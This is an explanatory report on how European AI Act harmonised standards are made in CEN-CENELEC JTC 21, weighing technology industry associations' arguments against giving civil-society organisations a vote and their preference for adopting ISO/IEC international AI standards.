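# What technology industry associations say about votes for civil society in European AI standardisation

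## How European AI standards are made, who votes and who takes part

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or helps a judge. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and let people oversee the results. The Act mostly leaves it to technical standards to specify how. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write those standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21.

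The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and only they cast formal votes on a European standard. Companies have no vote, and neither do the consumer, environmental, worker and small-business organisations that the EU pays to take part. Some critics want to give these organisations a vote.

### What a harmonised standard is worth

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but it can give a provider a *presumption of conformity*. Once the Commission has cited the standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the system then bears the burden of proof, according to the Commission's guidance on AI standards.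 For AI, the presumption can cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, the core of the high-risk rules, according to the Commission's request for the standards.

Most providers will probably take that route, so whoever writes the standards decides much of what the Act means in practice. Article 9, for instance, requires the risk that remains after precautions to be "acceptable". Someone has to decide what counts as acceptable for a hiring tool, and that is only partly an engineering question.

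The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016) that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), also known as *Malamud*, it held that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

### One standard from request to citation

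JTC 21's third working group has been drafting a standard on bias in AI systems and datasets through the usual process, which starts with a *standardisation request*, the Commission's formal order. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), the Standardisation Regulation, the Commission must consult the standards organisations and the EU-funded stakeholder bodies before issuing a request, and a committee of member states votes on the text. The Commission issued its AI request on 22 May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten subjects, including the governance and quality of datasets. CEN and CENELEC have a month to accept or refuse such a request, and the national standards bodies decide which.

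Experts then write the draft in the working group. National bodies nominate them, but they speak for themselves and their employers, not for a country. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the group's convenor, Davenport, outlined sections on assessing bias, reducing it in raw data and annotations, and reducing its effects. He wrote "help welcomed" beside the heading for measures of bias, and asked people who could contribute to seek a nomination from their national body or just send him papers. Any expert in the group may propose text or object to someone else's. The group works by consensus, so the weight of an objection depends on how many other experts support it.

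European Commission officials also follow the drafting as observers. Seven had registered by early 2026, five of them from one unit of the AI Office, the department that supervises the Act. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that these officials explain the law and point out problems but do not draft or vote.

When the draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC submit it to *public enquiry*. Anyone may comment through the national bodies, which then vote. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guidance page for members, sets out voting rules that matter for outsiders. A member that votes no must justify its vote in full. A member that sends technical comments should vote yes only if it could accept the draft without the changes it proposes, because CEN may skip the later vote. A member whose national committee cannot reach a consensus should abstain, so a determined minority can sometimes remove its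 country's vote from the count without persuading the rest of the committee.

If a second ballot follows, it is the *formal vote*. According to CEN's *Formal Vote*, the committee's chair and secretary decide to send out the final draft, and the national bodies vote again. The text is almost fixed by then, because CEN keeps technical comments on a final draft for the next revision. A consumer group that wants a different definition of bias has to get it accepted earlier, in the working group or at enquiry.

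CEN and CENELEC use weighted voting for some decisions, and CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) list a weight for each member. Standards requested by the Commission have separate approval criteria, which the two organisations added to comply with a 2022 amendment to the Standardisation Regulation, according to CEN's *Voting policy*.

In an invented example, five national bodies vote on a draft, with weights of 10, 10, 4, 3 and 3. The three smallest approve it, but the draft fails because they hold only 10 of the 30 weighted votes. The drafters then find a compromise that satisfies both large members, and the draft passes with 27 votes, with only one member of weight 3 still against. Opposition from a hundred civil-society organisations, or a hundred companies, would not have changed the result unless they had first persuaded a national body to change its vote.

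Once a standard is adopted, the national bodies must make it a national standard and withdraw any of their own that conflict with it. Adoption alone does not create the presumption of conformity. The Commission must first assess the standard, and for AI it has chosen to use its own staff instead of outside consultants. Under their checklist, for example, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen of these officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

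If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard. A member state or the European Parliament, but not a company or a consumer group, can lodge a formal objection before or after citation. The Commission must then decide whether to publish, restrict or withdraw the reference. When the Commission answered the Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act, and the work was running late.

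### What Annex III organisations may and may not do

The EU-funded stakeholder bodies are called Annex III organisations, after the annex to the Standardisation Regulation that lists their eligibility criteria. The four are Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers.

Under Article 5 of the regulation, CEN and CENELEC must "encourage and facilitate" their participation at five stages:

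- the proposal and acceptance of new work
- the technical discussion
- the submission of comments on drafts
- the revision of existing standards
- the spreading of information about adopted ones

The vote to adopt a standard is not on the list. The Commission must also consult these organisations before it issues a request. But the regulation gives them no right to appeal against a standard that the national bodies have adopted; any appeal would have to be made under CEN and CENELEC's own appeals policy. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation that would repeal this one.

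Within those limits, some of the four have real influence. SBS convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly observes. A convenor guides the discussion while a text is being drafted, which may give it more influence than one vote among thirty-odd at the end. However, the regulation does not entitle SBS to a convenor's role.

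Lack of money limits what all four organisations can do. According to the Commission, average annual EU support is €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. This has to cover every field of standardisation, from toys to AI. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in this work, described collecting feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job.

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, deals mainly with telecommunications. Unlike the other two, it lets companies join directly and vote in their own name. The Commission left ETSI out of the AI request, reportedly because it thought that American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. The 2022 amendment narrowed the difference by giving national standards bodies in ETSI the sole right to decide whether to accept a Commission request and whether to adopt the resulting standard.

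### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The best-known count therefore comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. For *Bias baked in* (2025), its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned JTC 21, then adding others whom colleagues had named in posts or who appeared in conference profiles.

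| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not in these groups | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

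The sample is incomplete. The Commission referred to more than 200 experts, and the researchers could not confirm every membership that people claimed online. They saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises the role, but consultants may be more likely to mention it than civil servants because it can help them win clients.

The Commission has reported a different balance from the Observatory's, based on a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group sent to JTC 21's experts in March 2025. It told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Outsiders cannot check the results, which are on a closed platform. The "independents" could well include consultants whom the Observatory counted with business, which may explain much of the difference. In January 2025 the Commission had told the Observatory that industry "still represents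 the majority of participants". Business probably has a majority among the experts, though the evidence is not conclusive, and nobody disputes that civil society is a small minority.

Both figures count the people who draft standards, but the national committees matter more for the votes, because each country settles its position there. At AFNOR, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry fills more than half of the AI committee and civil society 4 per cent. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though they must present the position their national committee agreed on, not the company's. A large company with offices in several countries can still join several national committees and argue its case in each before the European vote, while a national consumer group can do so only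 in its own country, if it can spare someone to attend and afford the membership fee.

At least two of the experts whom the Observatory found also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's main association in Brussels. Its members are national trade associations and large companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple. BusinessEurope is broader and represents national business federations from all sectors, such as Germany's BDI and France's MEDEF. Google and Microsoft have been among the companies that support it through an advisory group.

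### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory followed up its criticism with a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September by sending the Commission's president a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

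The complainant wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The complainant did not ask for votes for civil society.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail but rejected most of the remedies. It said that it held no record of the experts' affiliations. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not open them to the public, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that applying expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a strong argument against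 banning experts with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one against requiring experts to disclose who employs them.

Anjinho was not satisfied on transparency. In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had never ruled on whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

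The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration, noting that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make those bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), a headline that mentions the request for more transparency but not the finding of no maladministration.

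## Industry's case against giving civil society a vote

In late 2025 the Commission consulted the public on revising the Standardisation Regulation, and one option in its questionnaire was to give the Annex III organisations voting rights. BusinessEurope strongly disagreed with this option in its response, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation* (2025), dated 11 December. Such direct evidence is scarce. Three other associations, DIGITALEUROPE, Orgalim and the German employers' association BDA, published papers on the system in 2025 and 2026 that do not discuss votes for civil society, so their views have to be inferred.

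The same question covered six other ways of widening participation:

| Proposed measure | BusinessEurope's answer | Benefit it expected for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting rights for Annex III organisations | Strongly disagree | Very low |
| A guaranteed minimum share for particular interests | Somewhat disagree | Low |
| More transparency about who takes part | Neutral | Very low |
| Support for civil-society experts | Neutral | Don't know |
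| Support for small firms' experts | Neutral | Moderate |
| Training for European experts | Somewhat agree | Low |
| Simpler guidance for newcomers | Somewhat agree | Low |

BusinessEurope somewhat agreed that national standards work is inclusive and balanced, but was neutral about work at European level. It also complained that the questions were open to very different interpretations. This complaint was fair, because the form did not specify whether "voting rights" meant a say in a technical committee, at public enquiry or in the formal vote.

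BusinessEurope explained its reasoning in a supplementary paper, with arguments about money, expertise and the proper limits of standards. None of these arguments is directly about votes, so reading them as a case against votes requires some inference.

### Who pays

Industry is the main funder of European standards, and BusinessEurope thinks any revision must take this into account. It cites the 2011 impact assessment for the current regulation, which put industry's share at 93 to 95 per cent and the cost of making European standards at about €3 billion in 2009, or roughly €1 million per standard. It also cites a 2021 study for the Commission, which put the EU's contribution at 0.53 per cent.

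Industry clearly pays most of the costs, but these numbers are rough. The first set is old and covers every sector, not AI specifically. The study attributed everything beyond the 0.53 per cent to "other private/public actors", so industry may not pay all of it. *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper from Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, cites a Commission estimate that the contribution of industry's experts was worth about €1 billion a year between 2013 and 2015. BusinessEurope itself dismisses the Commission's newest cost figures as unrepresentative because they rest on 50 industry participants who answered over a summer.

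BusinessEurope wants the law to guarantee compensation for copyright holders if harmonised standards become free to read. This position supports an argument against giving civil society a vote only if one also assumes that those who pay for the work and supply the experts should control the result, or that they will leave if they lose control.

JTC 21 could not write much without company engineers, so companies' threat to leave should be taken seriously. But BusinessEurope blames industry's declining willingness to take part on the Court's rulings and the delays that followed, and offers no evidence that companies would withdraw their experts because four more organisations had a vote.

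Industry's claim to control standards because it pays for them is weaker. It is hard to see why anyone else should vote on a specification that a group of companies writes for its own use. But a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring system cannot opt out of the standard behind it. Companies also get something for their money, as DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that they contribute because they expect the standard to be cited, which makes it usable for legal compliance. Nor does payment currently buy a vote in CEN and CENELEC. If paying did create a claim to a vote, companies would have a better claim than many of the national bodies that vote today.

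The environmental organisation ECOS makes a related argument in *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation*, its response to the same questionnaire. It argues that the makers of standards need checks and balances because standards no longer deal only with technical or market questions and the EU uses them to carry out public policy. At a hearing in March 2026, Guido De Jongh of the trade union confederation ETUC said that businesses had historically developed standards for businesses, not for social or ethical needs, according to the highlights in *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), published by the EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society.

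BusinessEurope argues that harmonised standards should remain voluntary technical documents and that legislators should settle political questions first. It concedes that this has not happened with AI. Technical committees "end up having to make legislative decisions", it writes, "as seen with the AI Act". It proposes checking the Commission's requests before they go out. If that worked, the committee would have fewer value judgements to make, and civil society would have less need of a vote. But JTC 21 is making those judgements now, and by BusinessEurope's own description they are not purely technical.

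### Quotas and the shortage of experts

BusinessEurope calls minimum quotas "unrealistic" because Europe lacks standardisation experts in general. Orgalim also reports a shortage and says Europe is struggling to replace a generation of long-serving experts. Seats reserved for civil society could stay empty because nobody qualified has time to fill them, particularly in a subject as specialised as AI testing.

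This objection is reasonable against quotas but much weaker against votes. The Annex III organisations already send experts to JTC 21, and a vote would not require them to fill a fixed share of its seats. They would need people who could judge a finished draft, and some of their experts have already attended the years of meetings that precede the formal vote.

The shortage of experts is also partly due to a lack of money. ECOS reported the equivalent of 16 full-time staff working on standards across all fields. It spent about €2.1 million on this work in 2024, including about €1.5 million from its EU operating grant. It must apply for funding in advance, so if a committee overruns its schedule, ECOS may be unable to pay for its experts to attend the final negotiations. It fears that others could then use its absence to undo earlier agreements. De Jongh said that membership fees keep non-commercial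 organisations out of standards bodies. BusinessEurope, which regards the lack of experts as the main obstacle to quotas, was neutral on funding civil-society experts.

It also predicted that no change to participation would ever be "enough" for certain stakeholders. ECOS's response gives this some support, since ECOS asks for more than a vote. But a particular reform could still be good even if the critics went on to ask for another.

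### What the Code of Practice can prove

BusinessEurope's main example of unsuccessful participation is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in drafting the code, outside the standards system, between September 2024 and July 2025. BusinessEurope considers the outcome a failure and concludes that including 1,000 stakeholders "does not mean the result is legitimate in everyone's eyes".

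That is true, but no process would pass such a test. The complaint to the Ombudsman shows that the present standards system does not pass it either.

The more serious problem is that BusinessEurope describes a consultation and does not mention a vote on the text. Participants received three drafts and had 13, 27 and 19 days to comment on them, with the second period running over Christmas. We can therefore learn little from this example about what happens when civil society can vote. If anything, the code's participants were in much the same position as the Annex III organisations are in CEN and CENELEC, where they may comment but others decide. BusinessEurope's complaint is mostly about the deadlines, which left little time for internal consultation. That is a good argument against rushing, and ECOS also warns that fast-track procedures could favour particular companies at the expense of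 small businesses and public policy.

### Matters reserved for employers and unions

BusinessEurope also insists that standards must not encroach on matters that employers and unions (the "social partners" in EU terminology) settle between themselves. It wants the regulation to exclude staff management from service standardisation. BDA's *Enhancing employer participation in European standardisation* (2026) applies this to AI, saying that new requests for standards, "for example under the AI Regulation", must not extend to in-house human resources work.

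This matters for JTC 21 because its standards will cover hiring software. A standard on how developers test such software for bias is about a product, while one on how managers should use the software's rankings comes closer to what BDA wants to protect. The two would not always be easy to separate.

But this argument concerns what standards may cover, and it does not count against a union vote. ETUC represents one of the two social partners, so if a draft did cover workplace matters, giving ETUC a vote would help protect the rights that BusinessEurope and BDA invoke. BDA itself objects that the regulation names only the workers' side, and wants equal standing for employers on the ground that they too represent the public interest.

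### Industry's complaint that it is excluded

BusinessEurope says it once called for industry to have Annex III status. It argues that none of the current Annex III organisations can speak for industry as a whole, since the only business body among them represents small firms. It says CEN and CENELEC cannot speak for industry either, because their job is to run the standardisation process.

BusinessEurope complains that the Commission consults the Annex III organisations early on standardisation requests, but consults industry only on the annual work programme, which does not contain the technical requirements. It says industry otherwise learns of a request from a public notification website. The association asks to join the early consultation and says the regulation already permits this.

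This request seems fair and easy to grant. But although industry is involved late at this one stage, it has a large presence in JTC 21 and in the national committees that decide how countries vote. BusinessEurope and ECOS, though on opposite sides, both want influence at a point where someone else makes the decision. BusinessEurope complains that notification comes too late for industry to shape a request, and ECOS complains that "access" to the drafting is not the same as "effective participation".

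### DIGITALEUROPE's defence of the present system

DIGITALEUROPE argues that the system already includes everyone it needs to. Its paper *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (May 2025) describes a successful public–private partnership open to large and small companies, civil society and public bodies. The association argues that final approval by the national standards bodies confirms that a standard rests on consensus and reflects the state of the art. It sees problems in how the Commission applies the regulation but no need for a full revision.

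It also opposes a new EU agency to oversee the standards bodies. It argues that Europe has enough institutions but lacks coordination, and that another agency would blur responsibility, duplicate existing forums and threaten the standards bodies' technical independence. One of those forums, the Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT standardisation, already brings civil society together with governments and standards organisations.

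The paper does not discuss votes for civil society. DIGITALEUROPE would probably oppose them, because the paper expresses satisfaction with the existing structure, but this is an inference. The paper is even weaker evidence that Microsoft, Google or any other individual member holds that view.

When DIGITALEUROPE calls for more participation, it emphasises small firms and researchers. It proposes funding, training and exchanges between research and industry, and mentions "societal stakeholders" only in passing. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024), published a year earlier, uses "inclusiveness" in a different sense. It asks that nobody face discrimination because of where their employer comes from, and that any exclusion be based on evidence of wrongdoing rather than the location of a company's headquarters. This concern is understandable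 for an association with large American members, but it has little to do with whether a consumer group can influence a standard.

A more basic objection to the claim about consensus is that a positive vote shows only that enough national bodies accepted a draft. Consumer groups or unions may have opposed it and lost the argument inside each national committee. ECOS wants the regulation to affirm that consensus must reflect public as well as private interests, with the Annex III organisations representing the public ones.

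The proposals in DIGITALEUROPE's 2024 paper would also have given the national vote more weight. After a positive vote, the Commission should presume that a standard adequately covers the legal requirements, and should cite it if nobody lodged a formal objection within three months, the paper proposed. Civil society cannot lodge such an objection, so it would have neither a vote before adoption nor a direct way to challenge the standard afterwards. Leaving some of the affected groups out of the national bodies' vote is harder to defend when the law relies more on that vote.

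### Bitkom, Orgalim and BDA

The German digital association Bitkom holds a similar position to DIGITALEUROPE. It sees "neither need nor merit" in a general revision, though it would accept one targeted amendment to clarify the role of European standards in EU law. BDI, the German industry federation, was more open to reform by December 2025. In *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025), it asked the Commission to preserve the framework's strengths and correct its structural weaknesses.

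While the AI Act was still under negotiation, Bitkom welcomed the Commission's plan to request standards early but objected to the exclusion of ETSI, the telecommunications standards body. It predicted "very negative consequences" for a major part of European industry. The exclusion left AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, in which companies have no direct vote. Bitkom's summary does not give this as a reason for objecting, and ETSI's technical experience would be reason enough. Still, direct votes for stakeholders are not new in European standardisation. ETSI has long given them to companies, although the 2022 amendment now reserves final decisions on Commission-requested standards for national bodies.

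Orgalim is less wary of new institutions than DIGITALEUROPE. It would let either an EU agency or a central Commission office manage requests and citations, provided this "process owner" could not write requirements itself. It calls stakeholder participation essential to trust in the system. It also argues that outside bodies that help write common specifications, the Commission's fallback when standards are missing, should have no entry barriers such as membership fees. It does not say whether national standards bodies should drop their fees too, although De Jongh's complaint suggests this would help non-commercial groups.

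Orgalim wants to cut the public enquiry from 12 weeks to 8 and the formal vote from 8 weeks to 4. A company with a standards department could probably meet the shorter deadlines, but a national consumer group with one part-time volunteer might not. ECOS asks that national bodies allow enough time for consultation.

BDA, by contrast, makes an argument one might expect from a union or an environmental group. It warns that simplified documents, public tenders and standards from outside the recognised organisations weaken the participation rights of "societal and social stakeholders", but it does not propose turning those rights into votes.

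### Beyond a single vote

ECOS doubts that ordinary votes would be enough. It argues that industry outnumbers civil society, so the EU should explore "alternative mechanisms to traditional voting rights", such as vetoes or binding opinions.

The arithmetic supports ECOS, because if the four Annex III organisations each received one vote beside more than thirty national members, they could tip a close ballot but would lose most others. They would also often disagree among themselves, since a small software firm and a trade union may want different rules for monitoring staff. A vote would still give them some influence before the ballot, because drafters would have a reason to bargain for support they might need.

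A veto would give the Annex III organisations real power, but it is harder to justify. One organisation could hold up a standard that every country had accepted, and voters elected neither ECOS nor SBS. A veto could also further delay standards that are already late. A binding opinion limited to a defined matter, such as discrimination, would raise fewer difficulties, though someone would have to set its limits. ECOS also suggests asking the Annex III organisations whether drafters properly considered their views. This milder safeguard would leave the decision with the national bodies but make it harder for them to ignore an objection.

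At the March hearing, according to the EESC highlights, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum proposed a more fundamental change. He argued that the EU should stop outsourcing harmonised standards to the present organisations and have an accountable body with balanced representation develop them, and he named the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as models. This would answer the objection that private associations are writing law, but it is close to the centralised authority that BusinessEurope fears. ECOS would keep the system of national delegations but wants the national committees to become more inclusive. Since those committees determine the votes, reforming them might achieve more than adding four votes in Brussels.

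### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the current one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the proposal is meant to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, clarify when it may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute.

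The proposal would also require standards organisations to publish a list of all stakeholders involved in developing each standard, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary by a Greek organisation for open technologies. BusinessEurope had been neutral on more transparency of this kind, and the European Ombudsman called for more openness in November. Such lists could replace the competing estimates of how many JTC 21 experts work for business.

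None of these changes would by itself give an Annex III organisation a vote. That would take a separate provision on who decides inside the standards organisations. The legal text would show whether there is one, but the October news reports do not reproduce it.

Opening the system to other standards bodies could indirectly affect who gets a vote, because each body has its own rules on who may join and decide. Industry is divided on the idea. BusinessEurope strongly disagreed with it in its consultation response, fearing a "race to the bottom" between competing bodies. Orgalim wanted no additional European standards organisations, and BDA wanted standardisation requests to outsiders to remain exceptional. But Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. ECOS had said in advance that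 any organisation developing harmonised standards should have to give the Annex III organisations free access and follow the same decision-making model as the others.

Small firms, which the Commission particularly wanted to help, gave the proposal a mixed reception. Their European association, SMEunited, warned that the proposal risked reducing their role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, in a press release that EUbusiness published as *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). SBS, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized firms in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December.

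## Industry's case for relying on international AI standards

The technology associations would prefer JTC 21 to take its texts, as far as possible, from existing international standards. For AI, these come mainly from ISO/IEC SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A vote in JTC 21 would give civil society less influence over these texts than over texts JTC 21 wrote itself.

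DIGITALEUROPE makes the boldest claim, that existing international standards can meet "most regulatory needs, even in emergent areas like AI or cybersecurity". It says Europe should adopt them in full. In a footnote, it includes standards from the UN's telecommunications agency ITU, the web consortium W3C and the engineers' association IEEE, as well as those from ISO and IEC. But it does not list which standard would satisfy which article of the AI Act, so the claim is hard to check.

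BusinessEurope wants the EU to uphold the "primacy of international standards" and calls Europe's ability to adopt them its "utmost priority". In its consultation response, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision* (2025), it strongly agreed that the EU should adopt ISO, IEC and ITU standards faster, and expected a very high benefit for itself. It was neutral about making better use of other standards from outside the European system. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, would open that system further to consortia such as W3C.

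The main reason is commercial, since a company that sells the same software in Germany, Japan and Brazil wants to test and document it only once. Bitkom (2025) says alignment with ISO and IEC eases access to global markets and lowers costs, and DIGITALEUROPE complains that European additions to global standards take time, cost money and create trade barriers. BusinessEurope gives an example from lighting. In 2022 Saudi Arabia began to require the 2020 edition of IEC 60598, but the EU did not approve its own version until 2023, and the gap disrupted product approvals and launches. This is a good argument for adopting international standards quickly, but it applies less to AI, where the dispute is over whether the international text is suitable at all.

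BusinessEurope also argues that one shared standard lets experts work on a single text instead of separate European and global ones. This may be its best practical argument, because experts are in short supply.

Trade law also favours international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires standards to build on international ones where relevant, according to *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). But the agreement makes an exception where an international standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or safety. The trade argument therefore depends on whether SC 42's standards meet the AI Act's needs.

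Bitkom is more specific than the Brussels associations about which standards it prefers. In *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024), it asked for "clear priority" for adopting existing ISO standards on AI, which it expected to speed up the work significantly. Five months later, Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025) criticised "homegrown European standards" and named ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk management as alternatives, or the general standards ISO 9001 and ISO 31000. Bitkom argued that JTC 21 should write technical requirements that companies can meet within their existing systems, rather than define quality or risk management specially for AI. It noted that 1.25 million facilities worldwide hold ISO 9001 certificates.

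Bitkom's more than 2,200 members include nearly all the "global players", but its papers do not show what any one of them thinks of SC 42.

### How an international standard becomes a European one

The Vienna Agreement connects the international standards body ISO with the European body CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement does the same for IEC and CENELEC. Under either agreement, the European body can adopt a finished international standard, which then carries "EN" before its number. Or the two bodies can develop a standard together, with one leading the drafting and the members of both voting on the draft in parallel. Hilding and Fischer (2024) of Danish Standards summarised the Vienna Agreement as an "international first" principle in *European AI standardization and the AI Act*.

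JTC 21 has several times taken the simpler route of adopting an international standard. CENELEC's lists of new standards, reproduced on the Moldovan standards site standard.md (2024), include EN ISO/IEC 23894, the risk management guidance that Bitkom recommends. A later list on standard.md (2024) includes EN ISO/IEC 8183, a framework for the data life cycle in AI. Adoption makes these European standards, but it does not make them harmonised standards or give anyone a presumption of conformity.

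Joint development of AI standards by European and international bodies has run into trouble. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, October 2025) reported that ISO and IEC had turned down parallel work on two standards needed for the AI Act after CEN and CENELEC abandoned their consensus process for those standards. The United States and other countries opposed CEN leading the work. Alignment requires the international side to agree, and shortcuts that Europe takes to save time can make agreement harder.

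### Two meanings of risk

The best evidence on whether SC 42's texts are suitable comes from *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a late 2024 brief by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. According to the brief, existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The AI Act, by contrast, protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

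ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Act differ first in how they define risk. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. JTC 21 has been drafting a separate risk management standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9 of the Act. The last column of the table gives the JRC's expectations for such a standard, not the wording of the draft.

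| | ISO/IEC 23894 | Article 9 of the AI Act | What the JRC expects of a European standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is at risk | The organisation's objectives | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | A particular high-risk system | AI products and services throughout their life cycle |
| Force | Recommendations | Legal duties | Clear requirements that others can verify |
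| Remaining risk | The organisation sets its own criteria | Must be acceptable, after reduction as far as technically feasible | Criteria and priorities that providers must follow |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and unfairly marks down people who have taken time off to care for a relative. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the company would ask how this might affect its objectives, for example through lost customers or a lawsuit. If rejected applicants are unlikely to find out, the company could judge the risk small and accept it. Under Article 9, the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody finds out.

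A conscientious company could reach the same answer under ISO/IEC 23894 as under Article 9, because the standard suggests fairness and safety as possible objectives, but it lets the company choose its objectives. The standard also consists of guidance, and the JRC states that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot be used for the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore cannot be cited for Article 9 as it stands, even if its definition of risk is acceptable.

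ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer because it contains requirements, including one to assess how AI systems may affect individuals and society. But it covers an organisation's management system, so a company could be certified and still sell a biased product. The JRC wants European standards to complement this organisational focus with a focus on the product.

International standards have gaps beyond risk management. The JRC expects European standards to require data measures tailored to the risks a provider has identified, which existing ISO/IEC work did not cover. It also found that international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI.

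Other parts are reusable. The JRC thought SC 42's planned taxonomy of AI transparency could be a "solid foundation" if it covered risks to individuals and society. European standards could also build on international work on robustness, and some information security controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family would apply to AI. In each case, JTC 21 would still have to add requirements specific to the Act.

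DIGITALEUROPE's claim is therefore wrong about Article 9 and at best partly right about the other high-risk rules. It might still be true of "most regulatory needs" across all digital law. But risk management matters more than its share of the Act's articles suggests, because providers choose data checks and human oversight based on the risks they have identified. The JRC is part of the Commission. Its brief is also two years old, and SC 42 may have closed some of the gaps since. Still, DIGITALEUROPE cannot easily dismiss the brief, because it wants the JRC to play a larger part in defining criteria for harmonised standards.

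This criticism applies less to Bitkom's proposal to fit the new requirements into existing management systems. A company could extend its existing ISO 9001 procedures to check for harm to applicants. Someone would still have to write the requirement for that check, which is the part European civil society most wants to influence.

### Who decides in SC 42

National standards bodies vote in SC 42, as they do in CEN and CENELEC, but in SC 42 the bodies of the United States, China and other non-European countries also vote. BusinessEurope argues that the "one country – one vote" principle strengthens Europe, and in a sense it does, since Estonia's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Under ISO and IEC rules, a draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

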